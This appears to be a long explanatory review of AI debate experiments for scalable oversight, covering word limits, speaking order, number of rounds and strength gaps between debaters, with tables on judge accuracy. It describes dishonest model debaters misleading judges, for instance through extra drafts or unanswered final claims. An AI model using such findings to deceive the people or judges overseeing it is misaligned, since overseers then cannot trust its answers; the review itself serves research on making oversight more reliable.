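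The paper's text doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the short and long conditions. It reports only that accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, and that debate beat consultancy in every experiment. Tripling the length changed accuracy by at most six points if that range treats the two conditions separately, but the difference could be larger if it combines them.

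The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect, such as a five-point rise or fall in accuracy from a longer budget. If the 578 judgements were split evenly between debate and consultancy and between short and long, each combination had about 145. By a rough calculation, accuracy in the two debate conditions would have had to differ by about 10 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required difference is probably larger, because judgements on the same question are not independent.

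Their sixth experiment tested whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer. For the first time, they limited consultants to 300 words and debaters to 150. Debate still beat consultancy in 318 judgements on 16 questions, so its earlier advantage didn't depend on longer transcripts. The researchers also changed the debaters' prompt and added critique-and-refinement, so comparing accuracy with the fifth experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of the limits.

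The 86% to 92% accuracy range covers several word limits, but only debaters from the GPT-4 family. When Khan and colleagues later used two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, as debaters, human judges were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments.

Other researchers use a fixed length without testing it. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept debates to a fixed length while they tested whether random noise in a debater's feedback would help it choose better arguments, and found that it did in some scenarios.

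The theory of Chen and colleagues suggests that a debater that learns by practice needs more practice when arguments can be longer. They treat every possible text as a move in a repeated game, so a limit of n units of text allows N = 2^n moves. A debater's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the single best move every time. With a suitable learning algorithm, total regret over T debates grows no faster than √(T log N), which is proportional to √(Tn). The bound on average regret per debate is therefore proportional to √(n/T), so if the length limit doubles, the debater needs twice as many practice debates for the same guarantee.

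The result assumes a search tool that finds the best move in one step, however many moves there are. Real debaters have no such tool, and searching through longer arguments could take them many more steps. The calculation also describes how well a debater learns to win, and getting better at winning does not necessarily make the judge more accurate.

### Why did shorter debates fail to help?

In two earlier experiments on the same reading comprehension dataset, arguments from human debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. The debaters argued for their assigned answers and had at most one chance to rebut the opponent. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the experiments in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (both 2022).

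The titles suggest that the debates were too short, and Michael and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A debater who knows that the exchange will end after one rebuttal has less reason to avoid a false claim. If the judge can always ask for another round, the opponent may still be able to expose the false claim. They also note that their own judges, unlike Parrish and colleagues' judges, could ask questions and never saw the story, which Parrish and colleagues' judges had 90 seconds to read.

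Khan and colleagues' results make some of these explanations less likely. Their debaters could anticipate that each debate would end after exactly three rounds, and human judges still reached 88% accuracy. Judges who couldn't ask questions did as well as those who could, and model judges did no better with three rounds than with one or two. These debates had model debaters and verified quotations, so they don't directly test the earlier design, but they show that a short debate with a known end and a silent judge can lead to accurate judgments.

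The 90 seconds of reading are therefore a plausible cause. A judge who has skimmed the story already knows something about the answer, so the debate has less to add. The judge may also trust their own reading over the claims of two people paid to argue opposite sides. Michael and colleagues' judges had only the debate to rely on. In 91% of their debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

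The debates' brevity may still have contributed. An experiment could settle this by keeping the 90 seconds of reading and changing only the length of the debate. If longer debates helped those judges, brevity was part of the problem; otherwise, the judges' access to the story is the better explanation.

### People and models with 100 words per turn

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests a small budget, 100 words per turn, on factual questions that don't depend on a hidden story. Its debates cover ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each subject, the researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic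 aircraft, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, both writing at the same time.

The researchers asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. They chose the human judges so that about half held a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028). After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

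Judges changed their minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, but the gain doesn't show that they became reliable. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Gains were smaller in two other groups, which read debates before discussing them with other judges. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

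The researchers also gave the debates to language models. The table shows six judges with no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. The limit was the same for all six judges, so it can't explain why one improved and another got worse. Part of the pattern is explained by prior knowledge, since most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debate had little to add and could still mislead them. Gemma, the smallest of the six, started with the lowest accuracy and may have been unable to evaluate a much stronger model's arguments.

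When the researchers instructed judge models to hold a true or false belief, accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%, since half of the judges now started from a falsehood. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. The researchers had told the judges to answer from their assigned belief but to give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons, so the results partly depend on how each model balanced the two instructions.

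Before testing debate on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues ran debates on ten sets of questions for which the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information. On nine of the ten, debate was less accurate than the best method of having the model answer alone. Their later gain of 28 points came from questions that the judge could not answer without the debaters.

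Human judges reached 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' main test and 57.6% here, but the smaller word limit may explain little of the difference. Khan and colleagues also asked their debaters for 100 words, although they accepted up to 150. Their judges could rely on quotations that a program had checked, and 13 of the 16 judges who answered the survey said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. In the debates about mirror life and supersonic aircraft, the debaters had no hidden text to quote, so judges had to decide mainly on the strength of the debaters' claims.

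## How do speaking order and the number of rounds shift the advantage?

Two debaters with the same word budget can still be unequal, because one may write after reading the other's latest argument. An equal budget also does not determine how many rounds there are, who decides when to stop or who speaks last.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around. One debater says that the engine failed and quotes the mechanic's report. If the turns are sequential, the opponent reads this before writing, and can accept the quotation and spend the whole word budget arguing that the captain used the failure as an excuse. If the turns are simultaneous, the opponent has to open without knowing which passage will be quoted, and may waste words on something nobody disputes.

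Simultaneous turns delay rebuttal. If a debater makes a false claim in round two, the opponent can't answer it until round three. In the meantime, each debater may be answering points that the other has already dropped. Neither debater can answer claims the other makes in the last round.

Khan and colleagues used simultaneous turns throughout and showed each debater the transcript with its own arguments first, so neither copy of a model saw itself as the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by sequential replies. The table compares the arrangements over three rounds. A speech counts as a reply if the debater had already seen at least one of the opponent's speeches.

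| Turn structure | Replies by debater A | Replies by debater B | Final speech that nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | 2 | Both debaters' |
| Sequential, A first | 2 | 3 | B's |
| Simultaneous openings, then sequential | 2 | 2 | B's |

The simultaneous opening takes away B's extra reply and makes each debater commit to a reading of the story before seeing the other's. The sequential replies then let B answer A within the same round, which is useful when the judge is penalized for each extra round.

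B still has the last word under this combination. If the judge asks for another round so that A can answer B, B speaks after A again. Michael and colleagues assigned the two answers to A and B at random, so over many debates the last word should help true and false answers about equally often, though only one side has it in any one debate.

### Human judges and the first speaker

Liu and colleagues found that judges favoured the first speaker in their detective-story debates, so having the last word was not decisive. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates where neither side used a persuasive device such as added length, the figures were 75% and 32%, although only 72 people judged these.

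People may interpret later speeches in light of the first account they read. Liu and colleagues allowed no new evidence in the closing speeches, so the second speaker, who spoke last, could reinterpret known facts but couldn't introduce new ones when nobody had time to answer them.

However, the design can't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story. The honest side, which accused the culprit, spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never ran the same story in both orders. They say this balancing lets them estimate the effect of order without confounding, but with only four stories, the two in which the honest side spoke first could have been easier.

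Accuracy by story fits either explanation. Among the participants whose written reasons the researchers analysed, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the honest side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. If order made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the honest side spoke first in the two easiest stories. The reported p-value, below .001, was calculated as if all 369 verdicts were independent, so it doesn't account for some stories being easier than others.

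Other figures in the study give some reason to think that order did matter. Readers of the puzzle website, who had the full stories, didn't find the two stories in which the honest side spoke first in the debates easier than the other two. Of the readers who voted on the culprit, 82% and 58% said "guilty" in the first pair, compared with 66% and 88% in the second. But the study's participants saw only the debates, which may have made a story easier or harder to solve.

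The six language models that screened the debates also judged the four plain ones, choosing the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. In the same debates, 71% of human participants chose the first speaker. The models' split could easily arise by chance, and their verdicts on each debate are not independent. Still, the models showed no sign of the human preference for the first speaker.

To measure the effect of order on people, researchers would need to run each story both ways, with different participants judging each version.

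### Model judges and the second speaker

Carro and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates. Their four models debated 145 of the subjective questions in every possible pairing. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates.

Each pair of models met 290 times in the sequential format, so the second speaker would win about 145 times if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than that. The exception was o3, the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest.

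The way the models chose their stances may explain part of this result. Before each sequential debate, the model due to speak first picked a stance after reading a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote the description to conflict with the model's own beliefs, and models often switched to the stance such a judge would prefer. But the actual judge never received the description and had instructions to be objective. The first speaker therefore often argued against its own beliefs, which made models less persuasive.

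The researchers then reran each debate with the other model choosing a stance and speaking first. This balances the two models' skill, but not necessarily the stances. If both models chose the stance that suited the imaginary judge, the first speaker defended it in both debates and the second speaker defended the alternative. On a given question, the judge picked the same stance in about 86% of the sequential debates, whichever model defended it. A judge who preferred the alternative would therefore tend to give the second speaker two wins, even if speaking order had no effect on the judge.

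A cleaner test would assign the stances and run all four combinations of stance and speaking order for each pair. It would also need questions with correct answers to show how order affects accuracy.

The turn structure may also change the apparent strength gap between two models. In simultaneous debates, GPT-4o had an Elo rating 53 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, which predicts that it wins about 58% of their debates. In sequential debates, GPT-4o was 6 points below, which predicts about 49%. The difference could be due to chance or to the way stances were chosen. But if the difference is real, a rating from one format may not predict who wins in the other.

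The results from human and model judges conflict, but neither set is clear enough to establish a general rule. The studies also differ in subject matter and in whether the last speaker could introduce new evidence, so the kind of judge may not be the main factor.

### What does swapping positions correct?

Speaking order determines what a debater has read before writing, while position on the page determines which argument the judge reads first or which answer is labeled A. In a sequential debate, the first speaker's argument normally also comes first on the page, so a judge's preference for it could come from speaking order or from position. Position could also affect the judge in a simultaneous debate, because one argument still has to appear above the other.

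Researchers can correct for position in simultaneous debates by showing the judge the same debate twice with the arguments swapped, as Khan and colleagues did with model judges. If a judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and neither debater gains from its position. But the swap doesn't improve the judge, which still makes more mistakes when the correct answer comes second.

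Swapping the order of the arguments is less useful for deciding a single debate. If the judge picks the first argument both times, the two verdicts favor different answers, so the experimenter learns that position determined the verdict but not which answer is correct. With human judges, a second person has to read the swapped version because the first already knows the arguments. Any difference between the verdicts may then come from the judges rather than the order.

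Swapping the order of the arguments doesn't work in a sequential debate. Carro and colleagues point out that it would make the exchange incoherent, because the second speaker responds to the first. The alternative, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, is to hold a new debate with the other debater speaking first. Averaging the two results gives a fair comparison of the debaters' skill, but each debate still favours one side.

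Average accuracy can hide the effect of speaking order. Suppose the honest debater has a truth advantage of 100 Elo points, which means the judge picks the correct answer in 64% of debates when order has no effect. Now suppose speaking second is also worth 100 points. If the honest debater speaks second, its lead is 200 points and accuracy is 76%. If the dishonest debater speaks second, the two advantages cancel out and accuracy is 50%. When each debater speaks second in half of the debates, the average is 63%, almost the same as with no order effect, but the judge does no better than chance in half of them. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for each speaking order.

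### Do more rounds help the honest debater?

Extra rounds give both debaters more chances to answer, which should favour the honest debater if false claims get harder to defend under repeated questioning. But when Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds, the extra rounds did not raise judge accuracy, and weaker judges became less accurate after two rounds.

One possible reason is that more rounds also mean more text. At 150 words per argument, two debaters can write up to 1,800 words in six rounds, twice as many as in three. A weak judge may lose track of a long exchange, especially if the debaters repeat themselves. To separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more text, researchers could compare three rounds of 150 words per argument with six rounds of 75. The judge would have the same amount to read in both, but the debaters would have more chances to reply in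 the six-round version.

Another measure in the same paper seems to conflict with this result, because the dishonest debater became less convincing as the rounds went on. When a judge chooses between two answers, a less convincing dishonest debater should mean more correct verdicts. Both findings could be true if the extra rounds mainly made judges more confident in verdicts that were already correct, rather than correcting wrong ones. A judge who goes from 60% to 80% sure of the correct answer has become less convinced by the dishonest debater, but the verdict is the same.

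These results come from models that had not trained on debates, and extra turns might be more valuable while debaters are learning to argue.

### Who ends the debate?

If the number of rounds is fixed, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, both debaters know which speech is their last. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how many rounds to have and deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra one. They didn't penalize the debaters, because that would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

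A round of debate between people raised the judge's logarithmic score by an average of 0.09, which was more than the penalty for the round. In consultancies, and in debates between copies of GPT-4, the average gain was 0.01 or less, but judges still asked for more rounds. Their average final scores in those conditions were between −1.16 and −1.24, and they could have scored −1 by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping. The average score was better than −1 only in human debates, where it was −0.89.

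Some judges of human debates stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after a single round, having read only the two opening statements, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate at once, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning.

Judges got only about 24 of the 154 debates wrong, so these percentages represent about six debates and two debates. They also don't show that stopping early caused the errors, which we couldn't judge without knowing how many correct verdicts came after one round. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, judges who stopped then were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

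Overconfidence can make a judge stop early even if they follow the scoring rule perfectly. A judge who feels 99.5% sure expects a score of about −0.045 before any penalties. The best possible score is zero, so another round could add at most 0.045, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for that round. Stopping is the right choice if the judge's confidence is accurate, but in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

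Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one extra round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more. A compulsory second round would guarantee each debater one reply. Waiting after every change of mind would need a limit, because a judge who kept switching could never finish. A larger reward would make it more worthwhile for judges to continue for more rounds, but wouldn't influence a judge who feels completely certain.

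### How competitive debate divides speaking time

Competitive debaters have the same problem, and some formats use speeches of different lengths to deal with it. In the standard American high-school version of Lincoln-Douglas debate, one person, the affirmative, argues for a proposition and another, the negative, argues against it. Apart from time for questions, the speeches run as follows:

| Order | Speaker | Purpose | Minutes |
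|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affirmative | Opening case | 6 |
| 2 | Negative | Opening case and reply | 7 |
| 3 | Affirmative | Rebuttal | 4 |
| 4 | Negative | Final rebuttal | 6 |
| 5 | Affirmative | Final rebuttal | 3 |

Each side has 13 minutes in total. The affirmative speaks first and last, but it has only four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech, and its final speech is half as long as the negative's.

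In American policy debate, each team gives two long opening speeches and two shorter rebuttals. Both teams get the same speech lengths, but the negative team gives its second opening speech and first rebuttal back to back. In the high-school version, this block lasts 13 minutes, and the affirmative team then has five minutes to answer it. In return, the affirmative speaks last. In Public Forum debate, the teams alternate speeches of equal length, so the team that speaks second also speaks last. The order depends partly on a coin toss, whose winner may choose either a side or a speaking position.

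A shorter final speech may not offset the advantage of speaking last, even if both debaters have the same total speaking time. A debater can make a decisive new claim in a few seconds, so a time limit reduces the number of unanswerable claims but doesn't eliminate them. An even split of wins between the two sides wouldn't show that the advantage is gone, because one side of the proposition may be easier to defend. A proper test would keep the sides and propositions the same and change only the length of the final speech.

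Rules about content may limit the advantage of speaking last more than time limits do. Judges in these formats conventionally ignore new arguments in the final speeches, although a speaker may still use new evidence to answer an opponent's point. Liu and colleagues' rule also excluded new evidence. Debate judges have practice applying such rules and usually take notes on who answered what, which a member of the public judging one debate online may not do.

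AI debate makes it easier to test different speech lengths, because researchers can run the same debate many times. They could have two copies of one model debate with 150 words per turn, then shorten the second speaker's final turn until both speaking positions won equally often. Go uses a similar adjustment, giving the second player extra points to compensate for the first player's advantage. The right reduction would probably depend on the judge and the type of question. Shortening the turn could also hurt an honest second speaker, who may need those words to expose a false claim.

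### Does the last speaker win by default?

When both debaters are capable, an unanswered claim is probably true, even if the judge can't check it. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why their debaters quoted less of the story per round than consultants did. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has little reason to believe a claim without evidence.

The objection to treating unanswered claims as true is that the final speaker's claims also go unanswered, but only because the debate is over. Suppose the debate is about a story, and the last speaker says that the captain confesses his fear in the final chapter. The judge must accept the claim, and the last speaker wins. Both debaters can foresee this, so nothing they say earlier matters, and the verdict depends on who speaks last.

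The simplest reply is to count silence against a debater only if they had a chance to speak. The judge can then ignore new claims in the last speech and use it only as an answer to earlier ones. This removes the last speaker's automatic win, but it is hard to apply when an answer needs a new fact. An honest last speaker may have to quote a new passage to expose a lie, but if a dishonest one quotes a passage out of context, the opponent can't point this out.

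Another reply is to make the final claim something the judge can check. In the prime-counting game from 2018, the dispute ends with a single number that the judge tests directly, so it doesn't matter who speaks last. In debates about stories, the program that verifies quotations provides only part of this check. It would show that the captain's confession was invented, but not that a real quotation was misleading.

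Michael and colleagues' open-ended debates deter a false final claim better when another round is more likely. If a debater gains as much from a false claim that goes unanswered as they lose from one the opponent exposes, lying helps the debater on average whenever the chance of another round is below one half. In the experiment, debaters could see the judge's current probabilities, so they could sometimes guess that the judge was about to end the debate. Hiding the probabilities would make the end harder to predict, but the debaters would know less about what the judge still doubted.

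If both debaters give their final speeches simultaneously, neither gains from the speaking order, but both can make claims that the other has no chance to answer. If the judge believes both sets of claims, a debater who is willing to invent evidence has an advantage over one who isn't. The judge therefore still has to discount anything new in the last round.

The most cautious judge would ignore silence and decide only when one side has proved its case. Michael and colleagues describe this as a fallback for debates that are confusing or too complex to settle. This rule protects the judge from unsupported final claims but gives up some of the power of the original proposal, because a true answer would no longer win if its full proof were too long for the debate.

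## What happens when one debater is stronger but both obey the same limits?

Debaters with the same word limit and number of turns can still differ greatly in skill. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, all twenty debaters had the same word limits. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo had an Elo rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, with each submitting the best of 16 drafts. Given that 201-point gap, GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to win about 76% of debates between them. The full range of ratings was wider, because four other versions of GPT-3.5 ranked lower.

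Those two debaters wrote the same number of drafts, so the gap between them came from the models. Writing more drafts can also create a gap between two copies of the same model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts beat GPT-3.5 with one draft in 77% of debates, which corresponds to a lead of about 214 points.

In best-of-N, a model without access to the story rates each draft alongside the placeholder reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both rated the drafts and judged the debates, so debaters with many drafts submitted arguments that the judge model had already rated highly. Extra drafts help less as their number grows. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts beat the same model with four in 53% of debates, and doubling the drafts to 32 brought no further gain.

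### When can a weaker honest debater still win?

An honest debater wins more than half of its debates if its rating for arguing correct answers is higher than its opponent's rating for arguing incorrect ones. To see how this depends on skill, take a debater's strength to be the midpoint of its two ratings. Its rating on the correct side is then its strength plus half its truth advantage, and its rating on the incorrect side is its strength minus half its truth advantage. Subtracting the dishonest debater's rating from the honest debater's gives:

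honest debater's lead = average truth advantage of the two debaters − strength gap

The strength gap is the dishonest debater's strength minus the honest debater's. When both debaters have the same truth advantage, a weaker honest debater wins more than half the time only if that advantage is larger than the strength gap.

Suppose the weaker debater has a strength of 0 and a truth advantage of 100 points, so its rating is 50 on the correct side and −50 on the incorrect side. A debater 150 points stronger, with the same truth advantage, has ratings of 200 and 100. When the weaker debater is honest, it has a rating of 50 against the opponent's 100 and wins about 43% of debates. When the stronger debater is honest, it has a rating of 200 against the opponent's −50 and wins about 81%. The table shows the judge's predicted accuracy for other gaps in strength, with the truth advantage held at 100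 points.

| Strength gap | Accuracy when the weaker debater is honest | Accuracy when the stronger debater is honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 64% |
| 100 | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| 150 | 43% | 81% | 62% |
| 200 | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 300 | 24% | 91% | 57% |

With a gap of 200 points between the debaters, the judge still seems to do better than chance on average, but it picks the wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of the debates where the liar is stronger. The average hides a similar problem with speaking order.

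If the debaters' truth advantages can differ, the condition is that the weaker debater's truth advantage must exceed the difference between the two debaters' ratings on the incorrect side. The relevant gap is therefore in how well they argue the incorrect side, not in their overall skill. If the stronger debater in the example had a truth advantage of 200 points instead of 100, it would rate 250 on the correct side and 50 on the incorrect side. The weaker honest debater would then win half the time instead of 43%.

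### Mismatched debates in the tournament

Khan and colleagues' tournament results limit how accurate the judge could have been in some mismatched debates. Each reported win rate is an average over the two ways of assigning the answers to the debaters. If the weaker debater won 18% overall, it won at most 36% of its debates on the honest side, even if it lost every debate on the dishonest side. These are the weaker debater's average win rates in three lopsided matches, according to three judges who read the same debates.

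| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 8 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, 1 draft | Claude 2.1, revised after criticism | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, 1 draft | GPT-3.5, 16 drafts | 23% | 27% | 36% |

Doubling the figures for GPT-4-Turbo as judge gives its maximum accuracy in debates where the weaker debater was honest: 36%, 27% and 45% in the three matches. A coin toss would have been more accurate in those debates. The true figures are probably lower, since the weaker debater must have won at least a few debates on the dishonest side.

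Length may have contributed a little to the second result, because revised arguments tended to be longer even under the filter. Length is less likely to explain the third, where copies of one model argued both sides under the same word limit. The dishonest copy had multiple drafts and a sampling setting that made them more varied, which was enough for it to win most debates against an honest copy with one draft.

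The table also shows that the strength gap depends on the judge. In the match between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, the win rates correspond to gaps of about 262 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 188 with Claude 2.1 and 144 with GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply and were also more accurate in self-play. Replacing a weak judge with a better one therefore increases both the truth advantage and the strength gap, so it helps a weaker honest debater only if the truth advantage increases more than the strength gap.

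The tournament contains few matches like these because it was designed to rank debaters efficiently. It used a Swiss system, which pairs contestants with similar records. Each debater met four of the other nineteen, mostly ones close to it in skill.

### Why self-play accuracy says little about unequal debaters

If a judge picks the correct answer in 76% of debates between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, arguing for the correct answer gives a debater an advantage of about 200 Elo points. With the same advantage, an honest debater could face a liar up to about 200 points stronger before its chance of winning fell below half. Self-play doesn't measure how much stronger the next opponent will be, which could be 20 points or 300.

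Human judges seem able to tolerate a larger gap in strength between debaters. In Khan and colleagues' main test, they were 88% accurate, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 350 points. The gap itself may also be smaller with human judges. When Khan and colleagues showed people debates between copies of weaker models, the results for Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts were very similar, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. The researchers concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them.

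If so, a mismatch that misleads a model judge might not mislead human judges. But the experiment didn't test this, because each of those debates was between copies of the same model. A skilled liar could also find arguments that persuade people but that a ranking by model judges wouldn't reveal.

Some of Michael and colleagues' human debates probably paired unequal debaters, since half of the researchers who took part had less than a year of competitive experience. The 84% accuracy combines all the pairings. The team released the debates, so someone could estimate each person's skill and check whether judges did worse when the dishonest debater was stronger. But with 154 debates spread over 19 people, only a large effect would be visible.

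### Does the truth advantage grow as debaters improve?

Khan and colleagues found that arguing for the correct answer made every debater more persuasive, and that it helped higher-rated debaters most. They then ran self-play debates on a separate set of questions, and the accuracy of all three model judges rose with the debaters' ratings.

This suggests that when the debaters are equal, making both more persuasive also makes the verdict more reliable. But as a debater improves, it can also become more persuasive when defending the false answer, though its rating on the correct side rises faster. In the match between the two copies of GPT-3.5, the copy with 16 drafts could beat the other in most debates even when it had to defend the false answer.

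The benefit also seems to depend on having an opponent. In consultancy, best-of-N made dishonest consultants more persuasive relative to honest ones, and judges became less accurate. A debate in which the honest side is very weak lies between a debate of equals and a consultancy with a liar. It might even be worse than consultancy, because a judge who sees an opponent fail to answer may conclude that there was no answer, while a judge who knows a consultant is unopposed has reason to be suspicious.

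In a later study, Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each and rated debaters in the same way. Stronger debaters again led to higher judge accuracy across a range of tasks, including with a weaker judge, but the increase was smaller than in earlier work. Best-of-N made little difference, though it had a large effect on GPT-3.5 in Khan and colleagues' tournament. It may matter less for a debater whose first draft is already good, as the small gains for GPT-4-Turbo also suggest.

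How much debate helped depended on the task. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate led to more accurate answers than having the judge answer alone. When the judge and debaters had the same information, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped judges who were weaker than the debaters only slightly or not at all. If a judge learns little from a debate between equals, a modest gap in the debaters' strength could make the judge less accurate than answering alone.

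In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models ranging from Llama 3.2-3B to GPT-4o separately as judges and as debaters. They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On three of four sets of questions, more able models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role.

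Each match paired one judge model with one debater model, which argued both sides, so a more able debater model helped the honest side as well as the dishonest one. Engels and colleagues describe the flat line for the debaters as an expected result of having two adversaries. It therefore doesn't show that a highly persuasive liar is no threat. If only the dishonest debater had become more able, there would be no reason to expect the line to stay flat.

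The flat line also fits poorly with the idea that debates between stronger models are more truthful. If the truth advantage had grown with ability, judges should have done better with more able debaters, and the debaters' ratings as deceivers should have fallen. The results may differ because Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often they won debates, while the later study used Chatbot Arena ratings, and a model that people like there isn't necessarily a good debater. The later study also used only 20 questions from each dataset, so a few unusual questions could have affected every match.

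Engels and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For debate, they predicted a 51.7% chance of success when the final model was 400 points more capable than the first judge, which is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Their estimates for the other three games were lower, at 9% to 14%, but random players almost never win those games. The 400-point gap is between the judge and the debaters, so the debate estimate doesn't measure the effect of one debater being stronger than the other.

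### A strength gap between two copies of one model

Even self-play may not make debaters equal on every question. Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when they argued for positions they had said they held. Two copies of a model have the same beliefs, so one argues for what the model believes and the other against it. This helps the honest debater when the model's belief is correct, which may account for part of the truth advantage, but helps the dishonest debater when the model is mistaken.

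Carro and colleagues' study couldn't measure the effect on judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tested a version of debate that bears on it more directly. They assigned one debater the answer the model would have chosen itself and had a second argue for the alternative, then compared this with a consultant that chose its own answer. Judges were much better at rejecting the model's choice in the debate than in the consultancy when it was wrong, but did slightly worse in the debate when it was right.

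A copy that argues against the model's own answer can therefore still provide useful objections. But the comparison is with a consultant who had no opponent, so it doesn't show that the disbelieving copy argued as well as the believing one. An experimenter could test this by sorting ordinary self-play debates by whether the model answers the question correctly on its own, then reporting accuracy for each group. The group in which the model is wrong matters most for oversight, because a supervisor needs the debate to expose those errors.

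### How honest debaters lose

Michael and colleagues found poor use of evidence in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, and in 21% the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. These percentages correspond to about eleven and five debates, and the same debate can appear in both groups.

Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and the correct answer is that he had received a warning. A strong honest debater quotes the warning, while a weaker one quotes a description of the captain looking worried, which fits both the correct answer and the dishonest debater's claim that the engine was failing. Both quotations are a dozen words long. If the weaker debater then repeats its case instead of pointing out that the engine was working, the judge has no reason to prefer the correct answer. A higher word limit would help only if the weaker debater used it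 to quote the warning or rebut the claim about the engine.

Honest debaters also lost by making false statements. In 8% of the wrongly judged debates, or about two, the honest debater said something untrue and the opponent exposed it. Michael and colleagues hadn't told judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually decided against anyone they caught in an obvious one. This norm should favour the honest side when both debaters are skilled. If the honest debater is careless, it can favour the dishonest one, because the judge can't tell a misreading of the story from a lie. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

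In 38% of the wrongly judged debates, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's, so not every loss was the honest debater's fault. These percentages also don't measure how much each weakness lowered accuracy, since honest debaters who won may have left out evidence too, and won because their opponents did worse. The researchers acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies, in which case the 84% accuracy is partly due to weak dishonest debaters.

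Michael and colleagues also asked judges to rate debaters from 1 to 5, and the ratings show how much quality can vary under the same limit. People averaged 2.5 for responding to the opponent, while GPT-4 averaged 1.6. For quality of evidence, the averages were 2.5 and 2.2. People and GPT-4 never debated each other in this comparison, so it doesn't show how often a judge would have sided with a human liar over an honest GPT-4.

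### Would a different word budget narrow the gap?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined a measured strength gap with different word limits. Existing results support two opposite predictions. A tight limit may help the stronger debater, because choosing the best quotation matters more when there is room for only two. With more space, the weaker debater could include several quotations, one of which might be decisive. Alternatively, a generous limit may help the stronger debater, who can use the extra words to raise objections that the weaker one doesn't know how to answer.

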